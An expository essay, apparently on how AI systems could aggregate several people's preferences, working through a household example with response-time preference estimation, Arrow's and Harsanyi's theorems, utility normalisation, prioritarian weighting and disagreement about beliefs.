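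Using existing ratings and rankings of films, jokes and sushi, they showed their model how a person ranked four items and had it predict which of two others that person preferred. Training on best-of-three choices made the model 1 to 5 percentage points more accurate than training it on pairs. But its accuracy was between 1 point lower and 2 points higher than that of the standard extension of Bradley–Terry to several options. The more interesting difference was in the two-item sushi menus they used the models to choose. The standard model picked fatty tuna and tuna, which appeal to the same people. The best-of-three model replaced the fatty tuna with sea urchin, which divides people sharply, though some love it.

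### Timing the answers

People usually decide faster when one option is clearly better. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report this pattern in studies of people picking favourite colours and even judging which of two numbers is larger. Oddly, this means people spend longest on the choices that matter least to them.

Response times can help even with one person whose choices are erratic. The resident with the bad knees picks the terrace over the lift 60% of the time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that, without assuming anything about the shape of her randomness, the agent can safely conclude that she prefers the terrace if her lift choices aren't too fast. Within any given time, the share of her lift choices she has made must be at most 60/40 = 1.5 times the share of her terrace choices she has made. If she makes 90% of her lift choices within two seconds but only 30% of her terrace choices,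 the agent shouldn't conclude that she prefers the terrace, because 90% is more than 1.5 × 30% = 45%. Her quick lift choices on bad days are a sign that she cares much more on those days. The proof assumes that she always chooses faster when the difference in utility is bigger.

Researchers often use the drift-diffusion model from psychology to estimate preference strength from response times. The model represents a person's accumulated evidence as a point that moves randomly but drifts towards the better option. The person decides when the point reaches one of two boundaries, one for each option. A bigger utility difference makes the drift faster, so the person decides sooner and chooses the better option more often. The choice probabilities alone follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

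Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this model to recover the average utility difference from anonymous people who each answer once. Their method gives quick answers more weight than slow ones and estimates the distance to the boundary mainly from the fastest answers. In simulations, its error kept shrinking as they added data, while the error of the standard Bradley–Terry method levelled off.

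They also tested the method on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. They estimated from each person's choices how much that person cared about the amount and the delay, and averaged these estimates to get a target. Then they tried to recover the target from the pooled, anonymous choices. Their method reached a similarity of about 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for the standard method. That is an improvement, but the problem had only two features and the standard method was already close. The similarity score also measures only the balance between amount and delay, not the overall strength of preference, so this test doesn't show that the method gets intensity right.

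The method assumes that everyone has the same boundary, meaning that everyone is equally cautious. A resident who likes to think things over would seem not to care much. So would one who reads slowly or is answering in a second language, unless the agent subtracts the time spent reading. If the two residents who need the lift are also the oldest, timing could understate how much they want it, because they may take longer to answer any question.

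*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by comparing each person's response times only with that person's other times. If someone took 1.2 seconds to choose between one pair of answers and 2.3 seconds for another, the method trains the model to put a wider gap between the two answers in the first pair. In simulations, it matched the standard method's accuracy with 61 to 83% of the data.

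Response times didn't help when Kaufmann and colleagues tried them on MultiPref, a set of chatbot comparisons by 227 real crowdworkers. The researchers suspect that having to grade and explain their preferences distorted the workers' times. The workers' grades, "slight" or "clear", raised the score on a separate benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

Agreement between the four people who judged each pair worked much better and raised the score by 3 points. But agreement differs from strength of preference, because four people who each slightly prefer the same answer agree completely, while people with strong opposing views disagree. A developer who used agreement to measure intensity would therefore give strong preferences less weight when people disagree most.

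## Comparing strength of preference between people

Even if the house agent has measured every resident's utilities perfectly, it can't add them up, because each person's scale has an arbitrary zero and unit. Adding utilities requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person gains or loses more than another from the same decision. Such judgements are contentious, so it would be convenient to do without them.

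### Arrow's theorem

Arrow looked for a rule that turns the members' rankings into one group ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains his conditions, which come to this in the house:

- Ordering: the rule ranks the plans from best to worst, without cycles.
- Unrestricted domain: it works whatever rankings the residents have.
- Weak Pareto: if every resident prefers one plan to another, the group ranking puts that plan higher.
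- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two plans depends only on how the residents rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no resident whose preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that with two or more people and three or more options, no rule meets all five. The house agent only needs to pick a winner, but Conitzer and colleagues note that a similar theorem applies to rules that pick a winner without ranking the rest.

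The proof uses decisive groups. A group is decisive if the rule follows its members whenever they all prefer one plan to another. The five residents together are decisive by weak Pareto. Suppose the three rank the terrace first, the stairlift plan second and the lift last, while the other two rank the lift first, the terrace second and the stairlift plan last. Everyone prefers the terrace to the stairlift plan, so the group ranking must put the terrace above the stairlift plan. If it puts the terrace above the lift, the three have overruled the two. If it doesn't, the lift is at least level with the terrace and so above the stairlift plan, and the two have overruled the three.

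Either way, a smaller group has got its way on one pair of plans against everybody else. By independence, it will do so whenever people rank that pair in the same way. Its power also extends to other pairs. Suppose the three can always get the terrace ranked above the lift. If everyone prefers the lift to the stairlift plan, the terrace must also rank above the stairlift plan, whatever the other two residents think of that comparison. Repeating such steps makes the three decisive on every pair. We can then split the three in the same way, and keep splitting until one resident is decisive alone, as a dictator.

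### Why cardinal utilities are not enough

Arrow's rule uses only people's rankings of the options. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that replacing rankings with cardinal utilities, which also measure strength of preference, doesn't by itself solve the problem. Arrow's theorem still holds if nothing connects one person's scale to another's, as Börgers and Choo explain in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (2017).

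The two houses from the beginning show why. The terrace is worth 1 and the lift 10 to a resident who struggles with the stairs, but 1 and 3 to the mildly annoyed resident next door. If we subtract 1 from the first resident's numbers, multiply by 2/9 and add 1 back, 1 and 10 become 1 and 3. In the same way, we can turn any two different numbers into any other two in the same order. A rule that uses only the utilities of two plans, and gives the same result however we rescale them, can therefore depend only on their order. The agent could measure the gap against a third plan, but that would violate independence.

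The remaining option is to connect the scales. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, distinguish two kinds of comparison. A level comparison is about who is better off, for example whether *U*ᵢ(*x*) is greater than *U*ⱼ(*y*) for two people *i* and *j*. A unit comparison is about who gains more, for example whether *U*ᵢ(*x*) − *U*ᵢ(*y*) is greater than *U*ⱼ(*w*) − *U*ⱼ(*z*). The table shows which rules each kind permits. Maximin ranks plans by the utility of their worst-off resident.

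| What the agent can compare between people | Changes to the numbers that must not matter | Rule this permits | Choice in the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A separate zero and unit for each person | None that meets Arrow's conditions | None |
| Levels | One increasing function applied to everyone's numbers | Maximin | Stairlift plan |
| Units | A separate zero for each person, with a common unit | Utilitarian sum | Lift |
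| Levels and units | A common change of zero and unit | Both, and mixtures of them | Depends on the rule |

If the agent can compare only levels, replacing every utility with its square root doesn't change what it knows. Maximin still selects the stairlift plan, but the stairlift plan now also has the highest total, 9.67 to the lift's 9.32. If the agent can compare only units, adding 10 to each terrace supporter's utilities should make no difference. All three totals rise by 30, so the lift still has the highest, but maximin switches from the stairlift plan to the lift.

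### Can anyone make the comparison?

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that nobody can inspect two minds and compare their satisfaction, so such comparisons are value judgements, not scientific findings. William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist, had already written that he saw "no means" of comparing the amount of feeling in two minds (quoted in Narens and Luce, 1983). Arrow took the same view and wrote that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning".

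But people make these comparisons all the time. In an example from Greaves and Lederman, Donald gives $5 to a malaria charity because he firmly believes that a mosquito net will help a child far more than losing the $5 will hurt him. They add that economists who tried to avoid such comparisons effectively assumed that an extra dollar does everyone the same amount of good, which is itself an implausible comparison.

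Harsanyi tried to give the comparisons a firmer basis with a thought experiment, which Gandjour (2024) describes in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*. An impartial observer has an equal chance of being any member of society. The observer imagines living each person's life with that person's own preferences, and forms preferences between these lives. These are called extended preferences. Because the observer can consider gambles between lives, von Neumann and Morgenstern's method puts everyone's preferences on one scale.

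In the house, the observer might find life as a terrace supporter with a lift exactly as good as life with bad knees and a terrace. Both then get a value of 1. The observer might also be indifferent between being a terrace supporter who gets the terrace and being a resident with bad knees who has a 1/3 chance of the lift and a 2/3 chance of the terrace. If the lift is worth 10 to that resident, the terrace is worth 1/3 × 10 + 2/3 × 1 = 4 to its supporter. This reproduces the original table, including the stakes of 3 and 9.

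But another observer might give different answers. Harsanyi believed that everybody's extended preferences would ultimately agree. *Fair Utilitarianism* describes this assumption as much disputed, and Greaves and Lederman consider it false. If observers disagree, somebody has to aggregate *their* preferences. Even if we set this problem aside, Greaves and Lederman argue that the approach fails. They object that, depending on the version, it overrides people's preferences about their own lives, leaves a great many people incomparable, or brings other unattractive commitments.

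An observer's preference may also have nothing to do with who is better off. Gandjour recounts an example from Matthew Adler in which five people's incomes range from $20,000 to $100,000. An impartial observer might not mind which of the five she is, since the distribution is the same in every case, but the person with $100,000 is still better off.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman attacked the idea of comparing people by how well the world satisfies their preferences. According to a forum summary that Hausman has called accurate, his 1995 article *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* argues that the only way to make such comparisons is the "zero-one rule", which runs everyone's scale from 0 to 1 over everything they can conceive of. If utility is only a position in someone's preferences, two people who both get what they most want must be equally well off, and so must two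 people who both get what they least want. The rule works only for preferences that have a top and a bottom and that support cardinal utilities.

Hausman thought the zero-one rule's results were so implausible that we should stop equating well-being with preference satisfaction. For example, people who are good at imagining bliss would count as worse off, because their actual lives fall further short of it. Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, describes two people who both have their first choice in life, though one is depressed and the other is happy. The zero-one rule makes them equally well off. Sevilla would instead compare people's attitudes to their lives, ultimately through the corresponding brain states, but a house agent can't use this method today.

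In a critical note with the same title as Hausman's paper, *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub replies that Hausman's arguments for the zero-one rule fail. Weintraub adds that if a theory of well-being must yield ethically acceptable comparisons, other plausible theories also face difficulties.

The sceptics are right that choices alone don't settle how two people's gains compare. But the house agent has other evidence, such as who can't reach the bathroom, and it doesn't need an exact comparison. The lift keeps the highest total as long as the two residents' utilities are worth more than 60% of what the table assumes. At exactly 60%, it ties with the stairlift plan at 15. The residents could therefore seriously doubt the agent's estimate and still agree on the lift.

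### Recipes for a common scale

When people can't agree even on a rough comparison, they can normalise everyone's utilities, which means rescaling them by a fixed rule, and then add the results. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) uses range normalisation, which gives each person's worst option 0 and best option 1. Hausman's scale covers everything a person can conceive of, but a house agent would probably apply range normalisation only to the plans on its list.

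For each terrace supporter, the terrace then scores 1, the stairlift plan 2/3 and the lift 0. For each of the other two residents, the lift scores 1, the stairlift plan 4/9 and the terrace 0. The totals are 3 for the terrace, 2.89 for the stairlift plan and 2 for the lift, so the lift falls from first place to last. The lift also scores 2 in the house next door, where the stairs are only a mild annoyance, because range normalisation discards the difference between 10 and 3 that distinguished the two houses.

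Sen doubted that range normalisation was uniquely fair, since other methods treat people just as symmetrically. One sets the worst option at 0 and makes each person's scores add up to 1. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, prefer to give everyone's scores the same variance, a standard measure of spread. The table shows the totals under all three methods, before and after the agent adds a fourth plan. The new plan is a drum room next to the terrace supporters' bedrooms, worth −5 to each of them and 1 to each of the other two. Nobody prefers it to any other plan.

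| Recipe | Plans on the list | Terrace | Stairlift with small terrace | Lift | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Three | 3.00 | 2.89 | 2.00 | Terrace |
| Range | Three and drum room | 3.00 | 3.56 | 4.00 | Lift |
| Fixed total | Three | 1.80 | 1.82 | 1.38 | Stairlift plan |
| Fixed total | Three and drum room | 1.17 | 1.66 | 2.17 | Lift |
| Equal variance | Three | 0.85 | 0.62 | −1.47 | Terrace |
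| Equal variance | Three and drum room | 1.04 | 2.34 | 3.32 | Lift |

Adding the drum room makes the lift win under every recipe, although the drum room can't win itself. With range normalisation, the distance between a terrace supporter's best and worst plans grows from 3 units to 9. Each supporter used to score the lift a full point below the terrace, and now scores it only a third of a point below. The other two residents' scores don't change, because the drum room is no worse for them than the terrace.

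This violates Arrow's independence condition. All five residents feel the same about the terrace and the lift as before, yet a third option has reversed the group's ranking of the two. Whoever writes the list can exploit this. If the agent lists "do nothing" instead of the drum room, range normalisation selects a third winner, the stairlift plan, with 3.25 against 3.20 for the terrace and 2.75 for the lift. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, no recipe can satisfy independence if it also avoids dictatorship and never picks a plan when another is better for everyone.

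Dhillon and Mertens deliberately drop this part of independence. Their abstract opens by quoting an argument that the condition must be dropped if comparisons between people have to be based on their preferences. We can only tell that one person prefers the terrace to the lift more strongly than another does by seeing how both regard other options. Dhillon and Mertens prove that range normalisation followed by addition is the only rule that satisfies weakened versions of Arrow's remaining conditions.

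Börgers and Choo reach the same rule from simpler conditions. They define an exchange rate between two people as how much one person's chance of their best option must fall to make up for a rise in the other's. This rate may depend only on those two people's preferences. The rule must also treat everyone alike and can't depend on "redundant" options, which everyone considers as good as some gamble over the others. The drum room isn't redundant, since it is worse for the terrace supporters than anything else on the list. A plan that all five considered as good as a coin toss between the terrace and the lift would be redundant, and adding it wouldn't affect the other plans' scores under range normalisation. Under the fixed-total recipe, adding it would move first place from the stairlift plan to the terrace. However, the proof requires more than six times as many options as people, so it doesn't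 cover five people with three plans.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge recipes by whether they give everyone an equal say. The fixed-total recipe does badly by this standard. If one resident loves one of four plans and is indifferent between the rest, her favourite scores 1 and the others 0. If another hates one plan and is indifferent between the rest, that plan scores 0 and the others 1/3 each. The two residents' preferences are mirror images, but the first resident has three times the influence.

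Range normalisation favours people who sort everything into acceptable and unacceptable, because nearly every gap they care about is as large as the scale allows. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate this with moral theories, since comparing theories raises the same mathematical problem as comparing people. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a version of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy ones, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Under range normalisation, she should refuse to lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family.

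Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' case for equal variance starts with a person who is indifferent between all options and therefore has no influence. Equal say means letting everyone's scores move the same distance from that point. Ordinary straight-line distance matches the standard deviation, so everyone must have the same variance. If distance is instead measured by the largest single deviation, the same argument leads to range normalisation. They choose variance partly because a second argument supports it, based on how much a person can expect to gain from slightly more voting power.

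Giving everyone an equal say can be worthwhile even if some people really do care more. With range normalisation, the wine cellar that was worth 100 to a sixth resident scores only 1, while the lift scores 4. But a group that wants people with more at stake to have more power has no reason to give everyone an equal say over the stairs.

Normalising each decision separately also turns every recipe into majority rule when there are only two plans, because it makes every resident's gap the same size. The recipes can therefore produce cycles, as majority votes can. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest normalising once across all the decisions people might face. A resident who hardly cares about paint or curtains would then keep most of her influence for the stairs. The agent would have to estimate which decisions are likely to come up and how everyone will feel about them, which Cotton-Barratt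 and colleagues admit is much harder.

### Agents that act over time

An agent that runs the house for years needs a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation, and there are an enormous number to choose from. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) study how to choose one policy for several people. Each person has a reward function, which gives a number for every action in every situation. Researchers can try to infer this function from the person's behaviour, but its unit is as arbitrary as a utility's, so Alamdari and colleagues look for ways to choose a policy that don't depend on anyone's scale.

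They solve this by using ranks. The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of situations, so listing and ranking every policy is impractical. Instead, they describe a policy by how often it leads to each combination of situation and action. The possible frequencies form a solid geometric shape, and a policy's rank for one person is the share of the shape's volume taken up by policies that the person likes no better than that one.

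For example, the house agent might divide its working hours between the terrace and the lift. The three terrace supporters want as many terrace hours as possible, and the other two people want as many lift hours as possible. If the agent spends 70% of its time on the terrace, the policy has a rank of 70% for each of the three and 30% for each of the two. Adding up the ranks gives a version of the Borda rule, which scores an option by how often people rank it above others. The total is highest when the terrace gets all the hours, because its supporters outnumber the others. Alamdari and colleagues also propose max-quantile, which makes the lowest rank as high as possible. In this case, the agent would split its hours equally, giving the policy a rank of 50% for everybody.

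They prove that, for any number of people, some policy reaches at least the 1/e mark, or about 37%, for everyone. The policy at the centre of the shape does this because any flat cut through the centre leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. That policy doesn't depend on what people want, so their algorithm searches for one with a higher minimum across people.

The researchers tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can visit only one of five warehouses at a time. In one version, each of five people cared about a different warehouse, and the researchers multiplied each person's penalties for incidents by a random factor. The rule that maximises total reward almost ignored one person. The Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well, was 0.44 for this rule, 0.29 for the rule that helps the worst-off person first, and 0.02 for both Borda and max-quantile.

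The comparison favours the rank-based rules because Alamdari and colleagues measured each person's outcome on a scale normalised to run from 0 to 1. If the random factors had represented real differences in how much people cared, the policy with the highest total reward might have been right.

Ranks also depend on the list of options, as the normalisation recipes do. Suppose the house agent could spend time on a third task. The terrace supporters dislike it as much as they like terrace work, with lift work halfway between, and the other two consider it as good as terrace work. Max-quantile would assign no hours to this task, but adding it would cut the terrace's share from 50% to 41%.

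## Combining the measured preferences into one welfare score

Suppose the house agent has a number for each resident and plan, and everyone accepts that the numbers share a scale. It still needs a formula to combine the five residents' numbers for each plan into one score. The obvious choice is to add them up. In 1955 Harsanyi published a theorem that seems to show that a consistent group has almost no alternative to adding.

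### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem is about lotteries, which give each option some probability. As Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, state it, it makes three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences over lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency conditions.
- The group's preferences over lotteries meet them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

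Let *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ be utilities that fit the members' preferences, and *v* a utility that fits the group's. Then there are weights *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ and a constant *b* such that

*v* = *a*₁*v*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ + *b*

We can choose weights that are all positive if the group also prefers one lottery to another whenever somebody does and nobody minds.

The assumptions lead to a weighted sum, although none of them mentions addition, because of how they treat lotteries. A coin toss between the terrace and the lift gives each terrace supporter an expected utility of 2.5 and each of the other two residents 5.5. Suppose another plan gives them exactly those utilities for certain. Everyone is indifferent between that plan and the coin toss, so the group must be too. The group's score for a coin toss is the average of its scores for the two outcomes, so the plan's score must be halfway between the terrace's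 and the lift's. The same argument works for any other probabilities and plans. The group's score must therefore change at a constant rate whenever everyone's utilities do, and only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property.

Maximin fails this test. The terrace and the lift both score 1, because the worst-off person gets 1 under each, but the plan halfway between them scores 2.5.

*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small violations of the Pareto condition produce only small departures from a weighted sum.

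### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Suppose each terrace supporter has weight *w* and each of the other two residents has weight 1. The terrace then scores 12*w* + 2, the lift 3*w* + 20 and the stairlift plan 9*w* + 10. The lift wins if *w* is below 5/3, the stairlift plan wins if *w* is between 5/3 and 8/3, and the terrace wins if *w* is above 8/3. A group could therefore choose any of the three plans and satisfy Harsanyi's conditions.

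A weight of 2 might mean that the terrace supporters' interests count double, or that their unit of utility is twice as large as everyone else's. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that a theorem like Harsanyi's can't guarantee equal weights unless the scale of each person's utilities already has a meaning. In AI training, *The Sign Estimator* cites Harsanyi to justify aiming for the average utility of a population. The theorem supports some weighted average, but giving everyone equal weight requires a further argument about how one person's units compare with another's.

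*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) adds conditions that do fix the weights. Depending on the conditions, the result is range normalisation over the options now available or over every option that could come up. In both cases, the weights depend on which options are listed, as they did when the agent added the drum room.

### Whether the numbers measure welfare

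Sen objected that Harsanyi had proved a result about gambles without showing that it was about welfare. In a passage that Fleurbaey and Mongin quote, Sen complained that the theorem contains "no independent concept of individual utilities" to add up.

The objection can change the decision. Suppose both residents who struggle with the stairs hate risking their mobility. As we saw earlier, their answers about gambles could then give the stairlift plan a score of 8 from each of them, although it would improve each one's welfare by only 5. The stairlift plan would beat the lift's 23 if the agent added up the gamble scores (9 + 16 = 25), but lose with 19 if it added up welfare.

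The economist John Weymark added that even the sum is partly a convention. We could instead represent each resident's preferences by the squares of these numbers, which would keep all the options and lotteries in the same order. The group's score would then no longer be a weighted sum of the residents' numbers, even though their preferences would be unchanged.

Harsanyi answered that Sen wanted to maximise a sum of these utilities while "carefully disguising the fact that we are utilitarians". Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, admits that this misses Sen's point but thinks Harsanyi was right. On her account, words like "well-being" had no exact scale before decision theory to determine when one gain was twice as large as another. She therefore thinks Harsanyi was free to define one using gambles, and that the dispute is mostly about words.

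Fleurbaey and Mongin reply with a proof. They start with an observer who ranks riskless options by total welfare, as the classical utilitarians did, and assume that this observer can extend the ranking to lotteries without breaking Harsanyi's conditions. If people's preferences are diverse enough, each person's welfare numbers must then match their gamble numbers, apart from the choice of zero and unit, though the weights on different people may still be unequal.

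The proof shows that the agent can't value the stairlift at 5, add up welfare, handle risk consistently *and* follow the residents whenever they agree about gambles. It doesn't show that the stairlift is really worth 8. An agent with good evidence about how much a stairlift helps people could reasonably give up following the residents whenever they agree about gambles. But if it knows only how people answered questions about gambles, it has no basis for correcting the 8.

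### Tossing a coin for the ground-floor bedroom

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond challenged a different assumption, that the *group* should treat risk as von Neumann and Morgenstern require. Suppose the house has one ground-floor bedroom, and the two residents who struggle with the stairs want it equally. The table adapts an example from Fleurbaey's *Assessing risky social decisions* (2006). Each pair of numbers gives the first and second residents' utilities, in that order.

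| Arrangement | Heads | Tails | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first resident gets the room, whatever the coin shows | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| The coin decides who gets the room | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| The coin decides whether both get a room or neither does | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |

Harsanyi's sum is the same for all three arrangements. Diamond thought that tossing a coin for the room was better than giving it to one person outright, because a toss gives both a chance. But if the group considers it equally good for either person to get the room, the consistency conditions require it to consider any lottery between those outcomes equally good too. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* shows that even very weak ideas of fair chances conflict with these conditions.

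Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who act for others should meet higher standards of rationality than in private life. Sen answered that he didn't see why this condition was the higher standard, according to *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023). Peter Hammond objected that under Diamond's reasoning, no one could ever stop tossing the coin. Once it has landed, one resident is about to get the room outright, so another toss would again seem fairer. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal avoid this by letting the decision depend on whether a toss has already happened.

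Broome suggests counting unfairness as part of a person's utility. If missing out without a toss lowers the loser's utility by an extra 0.1, the first arrangement totals 0.9 and the coin toss has the higher total under an ordinary sum. The agent would then have to measure how bad the unfairness is.

Fleurbaey doubts that the coin toss adds anything. If a device has already selected a name that nobody can read, an impartial observer still knows that one resident will win and one will lose, just as if the name were visible. Fleurbaey argues that the same is true of a coin. The toss does make a difference if someone would otherwise give the room to a friend.

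The agent can toss a coin when two options tie without settling this dispute, since both give the same total. The dispute matters when, for example, the room is worth 1 to one resident and 0.95 to the other. A toss would then lower the expected total by 0.025, and Diamond's supporters might accept that loss.

### Extra weight for the worse-off

The sum is also indifferent between the second and third arrangements, although the third never leaves one resident behind. It pays no attention to how utility is spread. A common family of formulas changes this with a single number, *ρ* (rho), which is 0 or more:

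*W* = Σ *u*ᵢ^(1−*ρ*) / (1 − *ρ*)

At *ρ* = 0 the formula is the plain sum. At *ρ* = 1 it would divide by zero, so economists use the sum of logarithms instead, which ranks plans the same way the Nash product does. As *ρ* grows without limit, the ranking approaches maximin. A small gain to someone at utility *u* counts in proportion to *u*^(−*ρ*). At *ρ* = 0.5 it counts twice as much for someone at utility 1 as for someone at utility 4, and at *ρ* = 2 it counts 16 times as much.

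Raw scores for different values of *ρ* aren't comparable, so the table uses what Fleurbaey calls the equal-equivalent. If every resident had this level of utility, the result would be just as good as the plan.

| *ρ* | Terrace | Lift | Stairlift with small terrace | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.80 | 4.60 | 3.80 | Lift |
| 0.25 | 2.68 | 4.04 | 3.77 | Lift |
| 0.5 | 2.56 | 3.48 | 3.74 | Stairlift plan |
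| 1 | 2.30 | 2.51 | 3.68 | Stairlift plan |
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.56 | 3.57 | Stairlift plan |
| Maximin | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | Stairlift plan |

The stairlift plan overtakes the lift at about *ρ* = 0.38 and stays ahead from there. The terrace never wins.

The philosopher John Rawls defended maximin with a thought experiment much like Harsanyi's impartial observer, in which people choose principles for their society without knowing who they will be. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) contrasts the two conclusions. Harsanyi's observer maximises average utility, which gives no protection against extreme inequality. Maximin protects the worst-off, however much everyone else loses. Under maximin, a plan worth 3.1 to every resident would rank above the stairlift plan, even though two people would lose 1.9 each and three would gain only 0.1 each.

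Any *ρ* above 0 conflicts with Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose a plan is worth 2.4 to each terrace supporter and 5.4 to each of the others. All five would rather toss a coin between the terrace and the lift, because that gives them expected utilities of 2.5 and 5.5. But at *ρ* = 0.5 the plan scores 18.6 and the coin toss averages only 17.3, so the agent would choose the plan against everyone's preference. Fleurbaey defends such decisions. Someone who knew how the coin would land would know which two or three people it would leave with a utility of 1, and the residents agree to the toss only because they don't know this. The agent could instead apply the formula to expected utilities, which would respect the unanimous choice here. But its preferences would then break the consistency conditions for the group, as Diamond's do.

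The formula also needs a meaningful zero. The numbers in the table are gains over doing nothing, but the two residents who struggle with the stairs may already be worse off. Adding 10 to each terrace supporter's utilities, which earlier switched maximin to the lift, makes the lift win at every value of *ρ*. The residents must decide whether "worse-off" refers to how much people gain from this project or to how well their lives are going overall before they argue about how much priority the worse-off should get. If the agent uses gains, some of them will be negative, and the drum room, at −5 for three people, has no score for most values of *ρ*.

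### Choosing *ρ*

No measurement of the residents can reveal the right *ρ*, because *ρ* represents a view about fairness. The agent can ask people how much a resident at 4 should be willing to lose so that a resident at 1 gains one unit. For small changes, the answer is 4^*ρ*, so an answer of 1 means a *ρ* of 0 and an answer of 2 means a *ρ* of 0.5. The lift and the stairlift plan tie at an answer of about 1.7. It is best to ask before anyone has worked out which plan each answer favours.

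The agent could also learn the formula from past decisions. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi and colleagues (2024) study how to recover a decision-maker's formula when it belongs to a family equivalent to this one, using either the decision-maker's ratings of how good outcomes were for the group or their choices between pairs of outcomes. They prove that a reasonable amount of data is enough, even if some of it is wrong.

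For example, suppose the residents once had to choose between a project worth 2.5 to everyone and one worth 4 to three people and 1 to the other two, and picked the uneven one. If they were applying this formula, their *ρ* was below about 0.62, which is still compatible with either the lift or the stairlift plan. But they may have picked the uneven project because three people outvoted two, in which case the agent would mistake the majority's voting power for the group's view of fairness.

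Since people will disagree about *ρ*, the agent should report where the decision changes. "The lift wins below 0.38 and the stairlift plan above it" is more useful than a single winner. The agent should also report how measurement errors would move this threshold. If the lift is worth 8 to each of the two residents instead of 10, it ties with the stairlift plan at *ρ* = 0 and loses at any higher value. If it is worth 12, it wins up to about 0.58. A 20% error in measuring the benefit of the lift therefore affects the decision about as much as a serious disagreement about fairness.

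### When people also disagree about the facts

So far the residents have agreed on what each plan would do. Now suppose the lift needs planning permission. A builder offers a contract to build the lift if the council approves it and the terrace if it doesn't. The stairlift plan needs no permission. The terrace supporters are 90% sure the council will refuse, and the other two are 90% sure it will approve.

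Each terrace supporter expects 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7 from the contract, against 3 from the stairlift plan. Each of the other two expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1, against 5. All five therefore prefer the contract. But if the agent combines their beliefs and utilities in the most natural way, by averaging their beliefs and adding their utilities, it gets a 42% chance of approval and an expected total of 17.8 for the contract. The stairlift plan totals 19, so the agent would reject the contract.

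A better averaging method won't solve this in general. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that if a group combines its members' probabilities and utilities separately, accepts any probabilities they all share, and never picks an option when everyone prefers another, it has to take its probabilities from a single member. Philippe Mongin proved a related impossibility in 1995. As Peitler and Schlag summarise it, a group whose members differ in both tastes and beliefs can't respect unanimous preferences and also maximise expected utility with one set of probabilities of its own.

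Mongin blamed the rule of following unanimous preferences. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) explains that people's differing beliefs and tastes can cancel out, so that they want the same thing for incompatible reasons. Mongin called this spurious unanimity. Each side wants the contract, for example, only because it expects the other to be disappointed. Qu mentions another example, a duel that both parties expect to win.

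Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, therefore restrict the Pareto condition to choices in which everyone has the same beliefs about the relevant events. They prove that the group's utility is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of the members' probabilities. Under this restriction, the house agent could use the 42% and reject the contract, because the residents' agreement would no longer bind it.

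Even the restricted condition can lead to a bad decision. Suppose the house is sound, badly wired or built on weak foundations. One resident has seen a report that rules out bad wiring, and another has seen a report that rules out weak foundations. Each thinks the two remaining possibilities equally likely, so both put the chance that the house is sound at 50% and reject the lift as too risky. Because their probabilities match, the restricted condition requires the agent to reject it too. But the two reports together rule out both faults, so the house must be sound. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes this objection, and adds that a planner who knows enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition also knows enough to pool their information.

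*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a different test, in which unanimity counts only if some shared belief could make everyone prefer the option. The terrace supporters would want the contract only if the chance of approval were below 1/3, and the other two only if it were above 4/9. No probability satisfies both conditions, so the contract fails the test.

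A group can also use a set of probabilities instead of settling on one, an approach that *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) studies. If the agent considers every chance of approval from 10% to 90%, the contract's expected total ranges from 14.9 to 22.1, and it exceeds the stairlift plan's total only when the chance is above 5/9. Neither plan is better across the whole range, so the agent should probably phone the council before doing anything else.

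### A machine that serves two people

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, take the opposite approach to disagreement and let each person keep their own beliefs. They say that an AI system acting for several people or organisations (its principals) should follow a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another, when each principal judges by their own beliefs.

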